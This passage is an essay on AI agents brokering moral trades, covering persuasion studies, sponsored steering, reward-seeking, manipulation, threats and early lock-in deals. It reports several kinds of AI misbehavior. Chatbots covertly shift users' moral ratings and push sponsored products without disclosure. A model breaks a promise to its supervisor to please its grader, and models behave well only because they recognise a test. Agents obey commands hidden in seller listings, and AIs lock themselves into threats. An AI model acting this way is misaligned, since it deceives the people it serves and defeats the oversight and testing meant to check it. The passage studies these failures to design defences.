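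The most direct evidence on moral views comes from a small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Its 53 participants rated acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Neither had moved back two weeks later. Ratings of cases that people discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change.

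The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. The researchers report that they ruled this out, but a larger study should push some ratings toward the extremes. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that the influence went unnoticed. That evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

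### Owners with something to sell

Shahidi and colleagues point out that companies will design AI agents and make money from them. One way to do so is advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that by August 31, 2026, advertising in ChatGPT was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Advertising can benefit users by funding a good service for people who would never buy a subscription, and a broker for $100 donation swaps might have no other way to cover its costs. But a broker funded by advertising would have a reason to recommend whichever charity or deal paid its owner most.

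Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well such steering works. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Among people using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22 percent chose one, compared with 61 percent of those using a chatbot told to promote them. Adding a clear warning and a "Sponsored" label to the chatbot reduced its figure only to 56 percent, a difference that could be chance. When the chatbot was told to hide the promotion, 41 percent still chose a sponsored book, and only 15 percent noticed any bias.

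Participants could then swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. People's satisfaction with a choice is therefore a poor test of whether a broker steered them to it.

Most of these people valued their book at less than a dollar, so they had little reason to resist. Rebecca would surely defend her views on guns more firmly. But she and Christopher might be almost as easy to steer when they choose between Oxfam and a dozen other charities they both like.

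A hidden suggestion can be enough to make a model steer its users, though some models resist more than others. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights after a hidden prompt had suggested favoring certain airlines. The sponsored flight was nearly twice as expensive, but 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so 28 percent of the time, but in a test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship 98 percent of the time. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64 percent of the time and to poor ones 49 percent. Attestation from a sealed environment could help by proving to both sides which instructions the broker is running on.

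Users may also have a simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Victoria could ask her broker for a table of every available offer, with the price, the terms and any fee to the owner. This would not help if the broker left some offers out.

### Models that work for their score

A broker could be disloyal even if its owner wanted it to be honest. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking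 model and a loyal one behave the same way when the grader rewards what people want.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking the promise.

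| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what the grader seemed to want. A similar gap appeared when the task was to falsify a report. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, though more clearly in some than others.

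Suppose a company trains a broker with a grader that counts completed deals. A reward-seeking broker would have a reason to hide that Paul is about to give up meat anyway. If the grader used satisfaction ratings instead, the broker could score well by changing people's values until they were happy with the deals they got. A deal should be judged by the views the principal would have held without the broker's influence, but no grader can easily measure a deal that way.

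The experiment tested unreleased versions of o3, now an old model, that had no safety training, and it mostly used coding tasks, so it doesn't show that any broker on sale would act against its users. But it gives developers a reason to worry about what they reward, because the training that made the model more capable also made it more responsive to the grader.

### When the other side manipulates the broker

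Even an honest broker can be deceived by the parties it deals with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study done mainly at Microsoft, simulated a market where customers' agents bought meals and home repairs from businesses' agents. Some businesses advertised fake awards, fake reviews or frightening stories about competitors. Others hid commands in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden commands often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business.

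Even the strong models had a weakness that others could exploit without lying. They accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. A fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a slow one. Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

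If Victoria's agent behaved this way, it would buy a promise from whichever meat eater's agent answered first. Suppose three people would give up meat for donations of $300, $450 and $600, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that compares the offers pays $300, while one that takes the first pays $450 on average. The fastest replies might also come from people who make such offers for a living, including some who never ate much meat. A platform could prevent this by collecting offers for a day and presenting them all at once.

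The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The customers also wanted specific things, such as tacos and outdoor seating, so no business could gain by changing what they wanted. In a moral trade, Paul's agent could also try to argue Victoria's agent out of her priorities.

A broker can help the other side even without being tricked. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can work out what a buyer would pay from how the buyer's agent describes the buyer, even if the agent never mentions a price. If Victoria's agent introduces her as a lifelong campaigner against factory farming, Paul's agent can infer that she will probably pay a lot.

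### Duties of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors must put their clients' interests before their own. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that companies that develop or run AI agents should owe users a similar duty. The duty has to fall on the companies because the software has no assets to pay damages with. Courts probably won't impose it under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly, so legislators or regulators would have to act. Companies would have to disclose commissions, avoid steering users toward partners against the users' interests, use users' data only for the task, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

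This would mainly help against steering, and it may not help soon, because Genasci Smith and colleagues want to start with fields such as health care and finance. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see most breaches and lose little from each. If a broker's false report costs Victoria $300, she will probably never find out, and even if she did, a lawyer would cost more than that.

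Moral trade also makes it harder to say what loyalty requires. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) discusses whether a loyal agent should help a user choose a vape, given the harm to the user's health. An agent loyal only to Victoria's finances would tell her to keep her money, so her agent's duty of loyalty would have to refer to her moral aims as she understands them. A broker that serves both sides can't put either first, so the law would have to require it to be honest and impartial instead of loyal.

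### Limiting what the broker can do

One way to protect Victoria's values is to give her two agents. An adviser would help her work out what she cares about, for a flat fee and without knowing which deals were available, so it would have no deal to promote. A negotiator would use her answers to look for deals, but could not discuss morality with her and so try to change her mind. This protection is weaker if one company runs both agents and rewards them for the same results. Using two agents also makes negotiation clumsier, because the negotiator would have to send a written question through the adviser whenever an unexpected offer came up.

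Victoria could also record her values before bargaining starts. The broker may then accept a deal only if it beats the default under both her recorded values and her current ones, so persuasion can't make any additional deal acceptable. If the broker talked donor A into valuing the charity at 50 cents, A's recorded values would still require a rate of at least 0.80, and the offer of 0.60 would fail. However, the rule also blocks deals that A has come to favor for good reasons. A could update the record, preferably after talking to an adviser that knows nothing about the pending offer. The first record must also be made carefully, since whoever asks the questions can influence the answers.

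Audits work best against misreporting, if the auditor sees both sides' transcripts. Victoria's transcript shows the broker telling her that Paul wants $900, while Paul's shows that he asked for $200. A program could find such contradictions, and in a sealed environment it could do so without showing either person the other's messages. It is much harder to judge whether a broker pressured someone or framed an issue unfairly. *Just Ask for a Table* cites evidence that a good AI judge agreed fairly well with human raters on factual questions, at about 0.65 to 0.70, but scored below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. That judge was an older model, and newer ones may do better.

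A cooling-off period gives the effects of persuasion time to fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of the change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. If A's values faded at the same rate, A would value a charity dollar at about 40 cents after a month. The deal at 0.60 would then look like a $60 loss for each $1,000 redirected, and A would cancel it. But a deal at 0.70 would still look like a $30 gain, even though it was an $83 loss by A's original view. Waiting therefore catches only the worst deals. It might catch even fewer if changes in moral judgment last as they did in Teng's study, where nothing faded in two weeks. The money also has to stay in escrow during the wait, which is a problem if an election is three weeks away.

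### Human mediators steer too

The onlooker who suggested Oxfam to Rebecca and Christopher also steered them, since they might have liked another charity as much. Anyone who drafts the options, whether a human mediator or the Habermas Machine, has some influence over the result. That influence can also be useful, because good moral trades depend on someone suggesting trade-offs between issues. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) found that AI mediators suggested such trade-offs significantly more often than human ones.

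But AI can be a much stronger influence. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and by 4.1 points more than debaters who had practiced against it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed. A platform could set the same limit for any conversation in which a broker discusses its principal's values. This would cause little inconvenience, because most people don't need 300-word messages to decide between two charities.

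AI brokers are easier to test than human mediators because anyone with access can run them through the same negotiation thousands of times. Suppose two charities suit a pair of donors equally well, but only one pays the broker's owner, and the broker recommends that one in 55 percent of deals. Over 10,000 deals of $2,000 each, that charity would receive about $1 million more than under an even split. Testers couldn't reliably distinguish 55 percent from an even split with 100 test cases, but with 10,000 they would have almost no doubt. They could also swap the two sides' moral views, as with AI arbiters, to see whether the broker favors one of them.

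Reward-seeking weakens this advantage, because a model that seeks high scores has an incentive to behave well in a test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized an experiment as a test and sided with the user for that reason. Testers can make their cases more realistic by replaying real negotiations. The owner can also hide from the broker which charities pay the owner, though a model trained to increase revenue might learn to favor them anyway. An outside auditor should therefore compare the broker's real recommendations with the owner's list of payments.

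## Would stronger commitments also make threats more effective?

An enforcer that nobody can bribe or hack could still do harm, because it could hold people to threats as reliably as to promises. A *threat* is a commitment to do something another party thinks bad unless that party gives something up. The argument for worrying about threats has four premises:

1. Moral trade between strangers depends on promises that the other side can believe.
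2. The tools that make promises believable also make threats believable.
3. A believable threat can extract money or concessions even if nobody ever carries it out.
4. Some targets will refuse, and some threateners will then do what they threatened.

If all four are true, better enforcement will bring more extortion along with more trade.

In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources for uses he thinks worthless. Suppose she demands $1,000, and carrying out the threat would cost her $100. Without an enforcer, Bob can refuse and expect her to back down, because carrying out the threat would then gain her nothing. But she could lock $100 in a smart contract that pays for the mistreatment unless Bob's money arrives by Friday. She then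 can't back down, and she profits on average if Bob is more than 9 percent likely to pay.

If Bob pays, no animal suffers, but he has $1,000 less for the causes he believes in. A count of the threats people carry out would not include this case. Forethought suspects that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

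### Telling a threat from an offer

Paul could tell Victoria that he will go on eating meat unless she donates $600. This is an offer, even though it sounds like Alice's demand, because Paul would eat meat even if he had never met Victoria. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a threatened act as one that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in". Forethought makes a similar comparison, saying that Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice "had never been in the picture", whether or not he pays.

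Ord's man who takes up meat-eating to be paid to stop is a harder case. By the time Victoria meets him, he eats meat every day and will continue if she refuses to pay. He is making an offer if the default is what he will do from now on without payment, but a threat if the default is what he would have done in a world where nobody paid people to stop, because there he would not have started eating meat.

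A platform should judge the man by what he would have done without the prospect of payment. Otherwise anyone could turn a threat into an offer by starting the harm before asking for payment. Alice could begin mistreating animals on Monday and offer on Tuesday to stop if paid. The platform would have to apply this standard to every buyer, because Victoria, acting alone, may still have good reason to pay him.

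The same uncertainty affects donation swaps. Christopher thinks Rebecca's gift to the gun rights lobby would do harm. If she was going to give anyway, her willingness to redirect the money is an offer. If she doesn't care about guns and pledged the $1,000 only to divert his donation, it is a mild form of extortion. A verifier that can't tell what Rebecca would have done without the swap can't distinguish the two cases. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls it "quite difficult" to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

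### Commitment races

Threats also give people a reason to commit before they have thought. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that judge every action purely by its expected consequences. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to believable threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, since the other can only swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel first, and if both do so at once, they crash.

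Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about bargaining and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

The two rules can give nearly the same result. In Tomasik's race between evenly matched welfarists and ecologists, Nash's rule gives the welfarists 60.76 points and the ecologists 63.08, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them 60.80 and 63.04. If each camp's AI committed to the rule that favored its own side, the AIs would fight over about 0.04 of a point. They could avoid this by tolerating small differences, but each side would then have a reason to demand as much as the other would tolerate.

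A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how a short delay could cause the same kind of clash. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. They could instead make commitments that lapse if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down in that case invites others to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

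Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might change that. An AI can commit itself by altering its code and can more easily prove it has done so. It may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that AIs able to verify each other's decision procedures could make both aggressive and cooperative commitments more credible. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. They probably matter little for a deal like Victoria's, because if one meat eater commits to an absurd price, she can look for another meat eater. They are more dangerous when two parties must share one future and neither can walk away.

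### How much value could threats destroy?

Forethought argues that threats could cancel most of the value of the future even if people spent only a small share of resources on carrying them out. Suppose that share is *s*, and a unit of resources spent on a threat does *h* times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The fraction of value that remains is

1 − *s* − *hs*.

If *s* is 1 percent and *h* is 1, 98 percent of the value remains. If *h* is 50, only 49 percent remains, and if *h* is 99, none does.

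The claim about small shares therefore depends on the assumption that harm counts for much more than good, or takes far fewer resources to produce. Forethought describes three ways this could be true. The correct moral view might give more weight to bad things than to good ones. It might limit how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract, and count the two separately. Or some harms might take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. Forethought still expects a mostly great future despite some executed threats if value has an upper limit, goods can offset bads, and bads don't weigh very heavily.

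The argument also depends on people carrying out a meaningful number of threats. If both sides were well informed, they would rarely need to, because Alice gains nothing by threatening someone she knows will refuse. It is very hard to estimate how often people or AIs would misjudge each other. Forethought gives no estimate and says it has not studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because researchers fear that spreading it would make threats more common.

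### Defenses that work alone

Bob can adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, and he doesn't need anyone's permission to do so. If Alice knows he will never pay, a threat would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. But she has to know about his policy, and believe it, before she commits. If her money is already in the contract, his refusal sets off the mistreatment. Baumann adds that threateners might punish people who adopt such policies, to discourage others from doing the same. Bob's agent also needs a good way to recognize threats, or it will turn down honest offers like Paul's.

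Bob shouldn't assume that an AI agent will have a sensible policy by default. In early tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some language models tended never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. One example of a pointless threat is to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the user suspends a campaign. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may be more sensible.

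A *surrogate goal* is an extra aim that gives threateners something harmless to threaten. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on mistreating animals. She could then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get paid. If Bob's agent refused, she would burn $100 and no animal would suffer. Bob could still lose money, though, because his agent might pay her.

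Bob can adopt a surrogate goal alone, but it works only if Alice believes he has it and has a reason to target it instead of the animals. He could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against animals. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a major obstacle. For example, Alice might be able to recover $40 of her $100 by selling the meat, so burning the money would cost her more than mistreating animals. If Bob doesn't know this, he will set the surrogate goal too low for her to switch, and she will keep threatening the animals.

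Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. A three-step method worked much better than telling the model about the goal. It uses one prompt to detect a threat to burn money, a second to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third to get the model's response to the rewritten version alone. Training the model further worked about as well but had more side effects. The study tested only how targets respond, so it doesn't show that real threateners would switch to the harmless threat of burning money.

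### Defenses that need cooperation

Enforcers could refuse contracts like Alice's, for example by rejecting any contract that penalizes someone who hasn't signed it. This simple rule would block Alice's contract, because Bob never agreed to anything, but allow Paul's deposit, because he agreed to risk it as part of a deal he prefers to no deal. The rule would also block some honest offers, such as a contract that sends Rebecca's planned donation to the gun lobby unless Christopher redirects his. And one enforcer's refusal achieves little if Alice can use another. She could also write the smart contract herself, since a blockchain will run her code whatever its purpose. This defense therefore needs nearly every enforcer to take part, including whoever controls the blockchains.

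Laws against extortion need a government that can enforce them. They can cover threats to do something legal, as many blackmail laws do, so Alice might be guilty even if her treatment of the animals was legal. But a court would have to decide whether she would have treated them that way anyway. National law also offers little protection against threats from another state. Forethought doubts that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Groups that care about little that others can harm might see no reason to give up threats, which work better for them than against them.

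If people can't prevent threats and clashes, they may still be able to make them less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how both sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert full of oil. Each lets a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert or yield. By default, both countries arm themselves, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

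They could instead agree to stay unarmed and tell their commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it were still as bad as war. In the table, East's payoff comes first.

| What the commissions choose | Real payoffs if armed | Payoffs the unarmed commissions act on | Real payoffs if unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| East demands, West yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
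| East yields, West demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions act on the same numbers in both cases, so they should make the same choices. Only the payoff from a clash changes, from −3 to 1 for each country. If the chance of a clash is *c*, each country gains 4*c* on average, so the countries don't need to know *c* to see that neither can lose from the change. In one equilibrium of the game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so *c* is 1/16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

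The commissions must keep treating a clash as a disaster. If they acted on the real unarmed payoffs, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to win the desert, for a payoff of 2, would have a reason to refuse the agreement.

Both countries have to take part, because a country that secretly armed itself would get 5 and leave its unarmed neighbor with −5. So each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises, such as a promise to disarm, where if a promise is broken, the other side can see it afterward.

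The ecologists and welfarists could do something similar by agreeing that if their negotiations fail, they will honor the result of a simulated race instead of holding a real one. If a real race would destroy a tenth of the prize, each camp would expect 50 points from the simulation instead of 45. This is a form of what *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls renegotiation. Each side's program makes its usual demands, but if the demands clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both.

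Such agreements are possible even if the two sides disagree about who would otherwise win. Two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both refuse to settle by coin flip. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which side payments and other commitments move every payoff halfway toward 5. Each driver then gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 instead of 1 and the other still gets 5. Both drivers can accept this whatever they expect to happen. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

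If an agreement makes a clash less harmful, both sides may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join it only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. To check this, a party has to know what the other side would have demanded without the agreement, which is at least as hard to find out as what Paul would have eaten.

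## Should value compromises be fixed early?

In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists could agree on a compromise before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and an AI enforcer might then hold both camps to it indefinitely. They would avoid a wasteful race, but they would settle the future of wild nature while they still knew very little about it.

### The case for waiting

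Columbus returned from his first voyage to the Americas in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that divided the non-Christian world between them. *Carving up the Future*, an essay about decisions that are hard to reverse, points out that the negotiators had no maps, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean. Columbus thought he had reached Asia. The essay warns that governments and AI companies may soon make far larger decisions with similarly little information, perhaps in 15 days.

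Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists would be nearly as ignorant. Their compromise starts by removing insects, because the ecologists would miss them least. If later research showed that insects feel nothing, the ecologists would have given up part of nature and the welfarists would have gained nothing.

People's values can also change as they think. Someone might sell their claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many good uses for those resources. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, who favors some early deals, distinguishes this from ordinary bad luck, such as losing a bet. The worry is that people will later see that their reasons were poor when they signed, however things turned out.

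Moorhouse's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Every seller preferred the cash at the time. A deal can therefore be better than the default by both parties' own standards and still leave many people regretting it.

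Bad agreements usually don't last. For example, Portuguese settlers pushed far west of the line that Spain and Portugal had drawn, and a new treaty replaced that line in 1750. A capable AI enforcer might have kept the settlers east of the original line. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed statements of almost any values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions of years or more. If nobody can overrule such an institution, a mistake in its founding agreement could last just as long.

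### Deals that disappear when people learn more

Moorhouse replies that some good deals are possible only while the parties share the same uncertainty. A homeowner, for example, can insure against lightning only before it strikes. Moorhouse describes three kinds of early deal, which depend on uncertainty about who will get the larger share of future resources, how much there will be to share, or which moral view will prove right.

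A deal between the United States and China over their shares has the highest stakes. In Moorhouse's example, the winner of a race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. He values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase counts the same. An even chance of winning is then worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, because the average of log₁₀ 10,000 (4) and log₁₀ 1 (0) is 2, the logarithm of 100. An even split would give each country 5,000 units.

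If the United States has a chance *p* of winning, the race is worth 10^(4*p*) guaranteed units to it and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) to China. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both amounts. Moorhouse proves that this surplus shrinks on average as the countries learn more about who will win, whatever the odds are now.

That result doesn't show how much the countries lose by delaying, but the loss can be calculated from the same numbers. Suppose the countries start with even odds and wait until one of them has the chance of winning shown below. They then sign a deal that gives each what the race is worth to it plus half the surplus. The last column shows how many guaranteed units each country should value as highly as this plan today, before either knows who will lead.

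| Leader's chance when they sign | Surplus | Leader gets | Other side gets | Worth to each today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (they sign now) | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 95% | 3,689 | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 |
| 99% | 879 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| They never sign | 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

Each country loses only 8 percent if they wait to sign until one has a 90 percent chance of winning, but 98 percent if they never sign. The example is therefore a strong argument for making a deal before the race is nearly over, but a weak one for making it at the first opportunity. If a few years of study would improve the terms by a tenth, the countries should wait, unless a sudden breakthrough could settle the race in the meantime.

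The country that is behind has more reason to hurry. Moorhouse points out that if the surplus is split evenly, the leading country expects to get more by waiting. But the country that is behind can offer it better terms now, and both can gain because delay wastes part of the surplus.

### Insurance and bets on moral truth

People who don't yet know how much there will be to share can trade a kind of insurance. Moorhouse imagines two people who will each have 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they turn out to be scarce, with both outcomes equally likely. Suppose one is a utilitarian who values every unit equally, because each can support another happy life. The other is a conservationist with a limited project, who values resources by their logarithm. They agree that the conservationist will give the utilitarian 30 units if resources are plentiful and receive 8 if they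 are scarce.

| | If plentiful | If scarce | Worth as a guaranteed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Utilitarian, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Conservationist, no deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Conservationist, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

The deal counts as a moral trade because the two people's moral views give them different attitudes to risk. Once they know resources are plentiful, the conservationist has nothing left to insure against, and the utilitarian can no longer get the 30 units this way.

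People can also bet on moral questions, as Ava and Ben did when they let an AI arbiter decide whether total well-being is what matters. Ava nearly doubled her expected impact by buying all of Ben's resources in the case where her view proves correct. With only one partner as rich as she is, she can't do much better than that. In a large market she could sell everything she would own if her view were wrong. If her view has a probability *q* of being right and makes resources *m* times as valuable, her expected impact grows by a factor of

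*m*/(*qm* + 1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10 percent and *m* at 100, the factor is about 9. It can't exceed 10, however large *m* is, because she can't get more than ten units for each one she started with.

Such bets would move resources toward people whose moral view the arbiter accepts, while Moorhouse hopes they would favor people who act on the correct one. The difference may not matter much when people bet a few units, but if Ava and many others staked everything they had, a mistaken verdict could shape the whole future.

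### How a fair compromise can drift

Tomasik's two camps might prefer a single AI that serves both. If they have different factual beliefs, its weights should shift toward the better predictor, as Critch and Russell proved. At any time, each camp's weight is proportional to

(its starting weight) × (the probability its beliefs gave to what the AI has observed).

The observations needn't have any moral importance. Alice and Bob didn't care what color their cake was, but the color decided who ate it.

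Suppose the ecologists and welfarists disagree about the result of a coming survey, and each camp is 60 percent sure its own prediction is right. Nash's bargaining rule gives them the fixed compromise in the first row of the next table. If they instead start with weights of 48 and 52 percent and let the AI adjust the weights after the survey, both expect to do better than under the fixed compromise.

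| | Welfarists' points | Ecologists' points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compromise | 61 | 63 |
| Shared AI, if the welfarists predicted correctly | 81 | 34 |
| Shared AI, if the ecologists predicted correctly | 36 | 87 |
| What each camp expects from the shared AI | 63 | 66 |

Both camps should sign, but one will end up with about 35 points, below the 50 it expected from a race, and will then have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties still honor them after the bets have been settled.

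Small disagreements about probabilities can add up to large shifts in weight over time. Suppose two camps start with equal weights, and one thinks an event has a 60 percent chance of happening each year while the other thinks 40 percent. Each year multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1.5 in favor of the camp whose forecast was closer. A camp that has been closer in five more years than the other holds 88 percent of the total weight. Luck alone can produce such a lead. If the true chance is 50 percent, so that both camps are equally wrong, there is still a 42 percent chance that one of them will have at least 88 percent of the weight after 25 years.

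Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small simulation of this process. An agent moved across a grid on behalf of two principals who wanted it to reach different goals. The first principal believed that the agent's moves always worked, and the second believed that they failed 20 percent of the time. When moves always worked, the agent initially headed for the second principal's goal but turned toward the first principal's after eight successes in a row. When moves could fail, the agent's first move failed, and the first principal, who had thought this impossible, immediately lost all influence.

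The researchers also estimated what the losing principal would expect from the agent at each step. This expectation fell sharply when the agent changed course, which they suggest might tempt a principal in that position to stop cooperating.

When the AI drifts toward one principal's values, it has only learned which principal made better predictions, and good forecasters can have terrible values. An observer could still mistake the drift for moral progress. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* remarks that, to someone who made decisions this way, such a shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

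The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Early bargainers may disagree only because one has seen evidence the other hasn't. If they built the AI too soon, that temporary ignorance would lead to a lasting loss of influence. They should therefore share what they know first, although each may be reluctant to, because a party with better information can expect to win the bets.

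A floor guaranteeing each camp at least the 50 points it expected from a race would remove much of the danger. Under this rule, the AI could broker a deal that gives the welfarists 70.7 points and the ecologists 50 if the welfarists predict the survey correctly, and the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75 if the ecologists do. The welfarists would then expect 0.6 × 70.7 + 0.4 × 50 = 62.4 points and the ecologists 65, so both would keep at least two-thirds of the expected gain from betting, and the loser would have much less reason to quit.

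### Agreeing on principles instead of terms

In a discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of Moorhouse's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that parties could leave most of the terms open, agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting the wiser people of the future to interpret them fairly. He also suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any that Moorhouse describes. The ecologists and welfarists might agree, for example, that each camp should get what it cares about most, without mentioning insects or a figure of 60 percent.

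*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, by Cullen O'Keefe, applies lawyers' long experience with such agreements to contracts that people sign before advanced AI and must perform afterward. These people don't know which outcome will occur, may not know what all the possible outcomes are, and may be unfamiliar with even the outcomes they can name. A contract can set terms for the outcomes they foresee, but not for those nobody has thought of.

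O'Keefe's main advice is to leave some binding decisions for later and to set limits on them now. The report surveys five legal tools for this:

| Tool | What it leaves for later | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Whether one side accepts an offer | The side that made the offer can't withdraw it |
| Release when a basic assumption fails | Whether the duty still applies | Courts set a high bar |
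| Broad standard, such as "best efforts" | What the duty requires | Courts may find it too vague |
| Renegotiation | The new terms | The parties may not agree on any |
| Decision by an outsider | Who is right in a dispute | There may be little chance to appeal |

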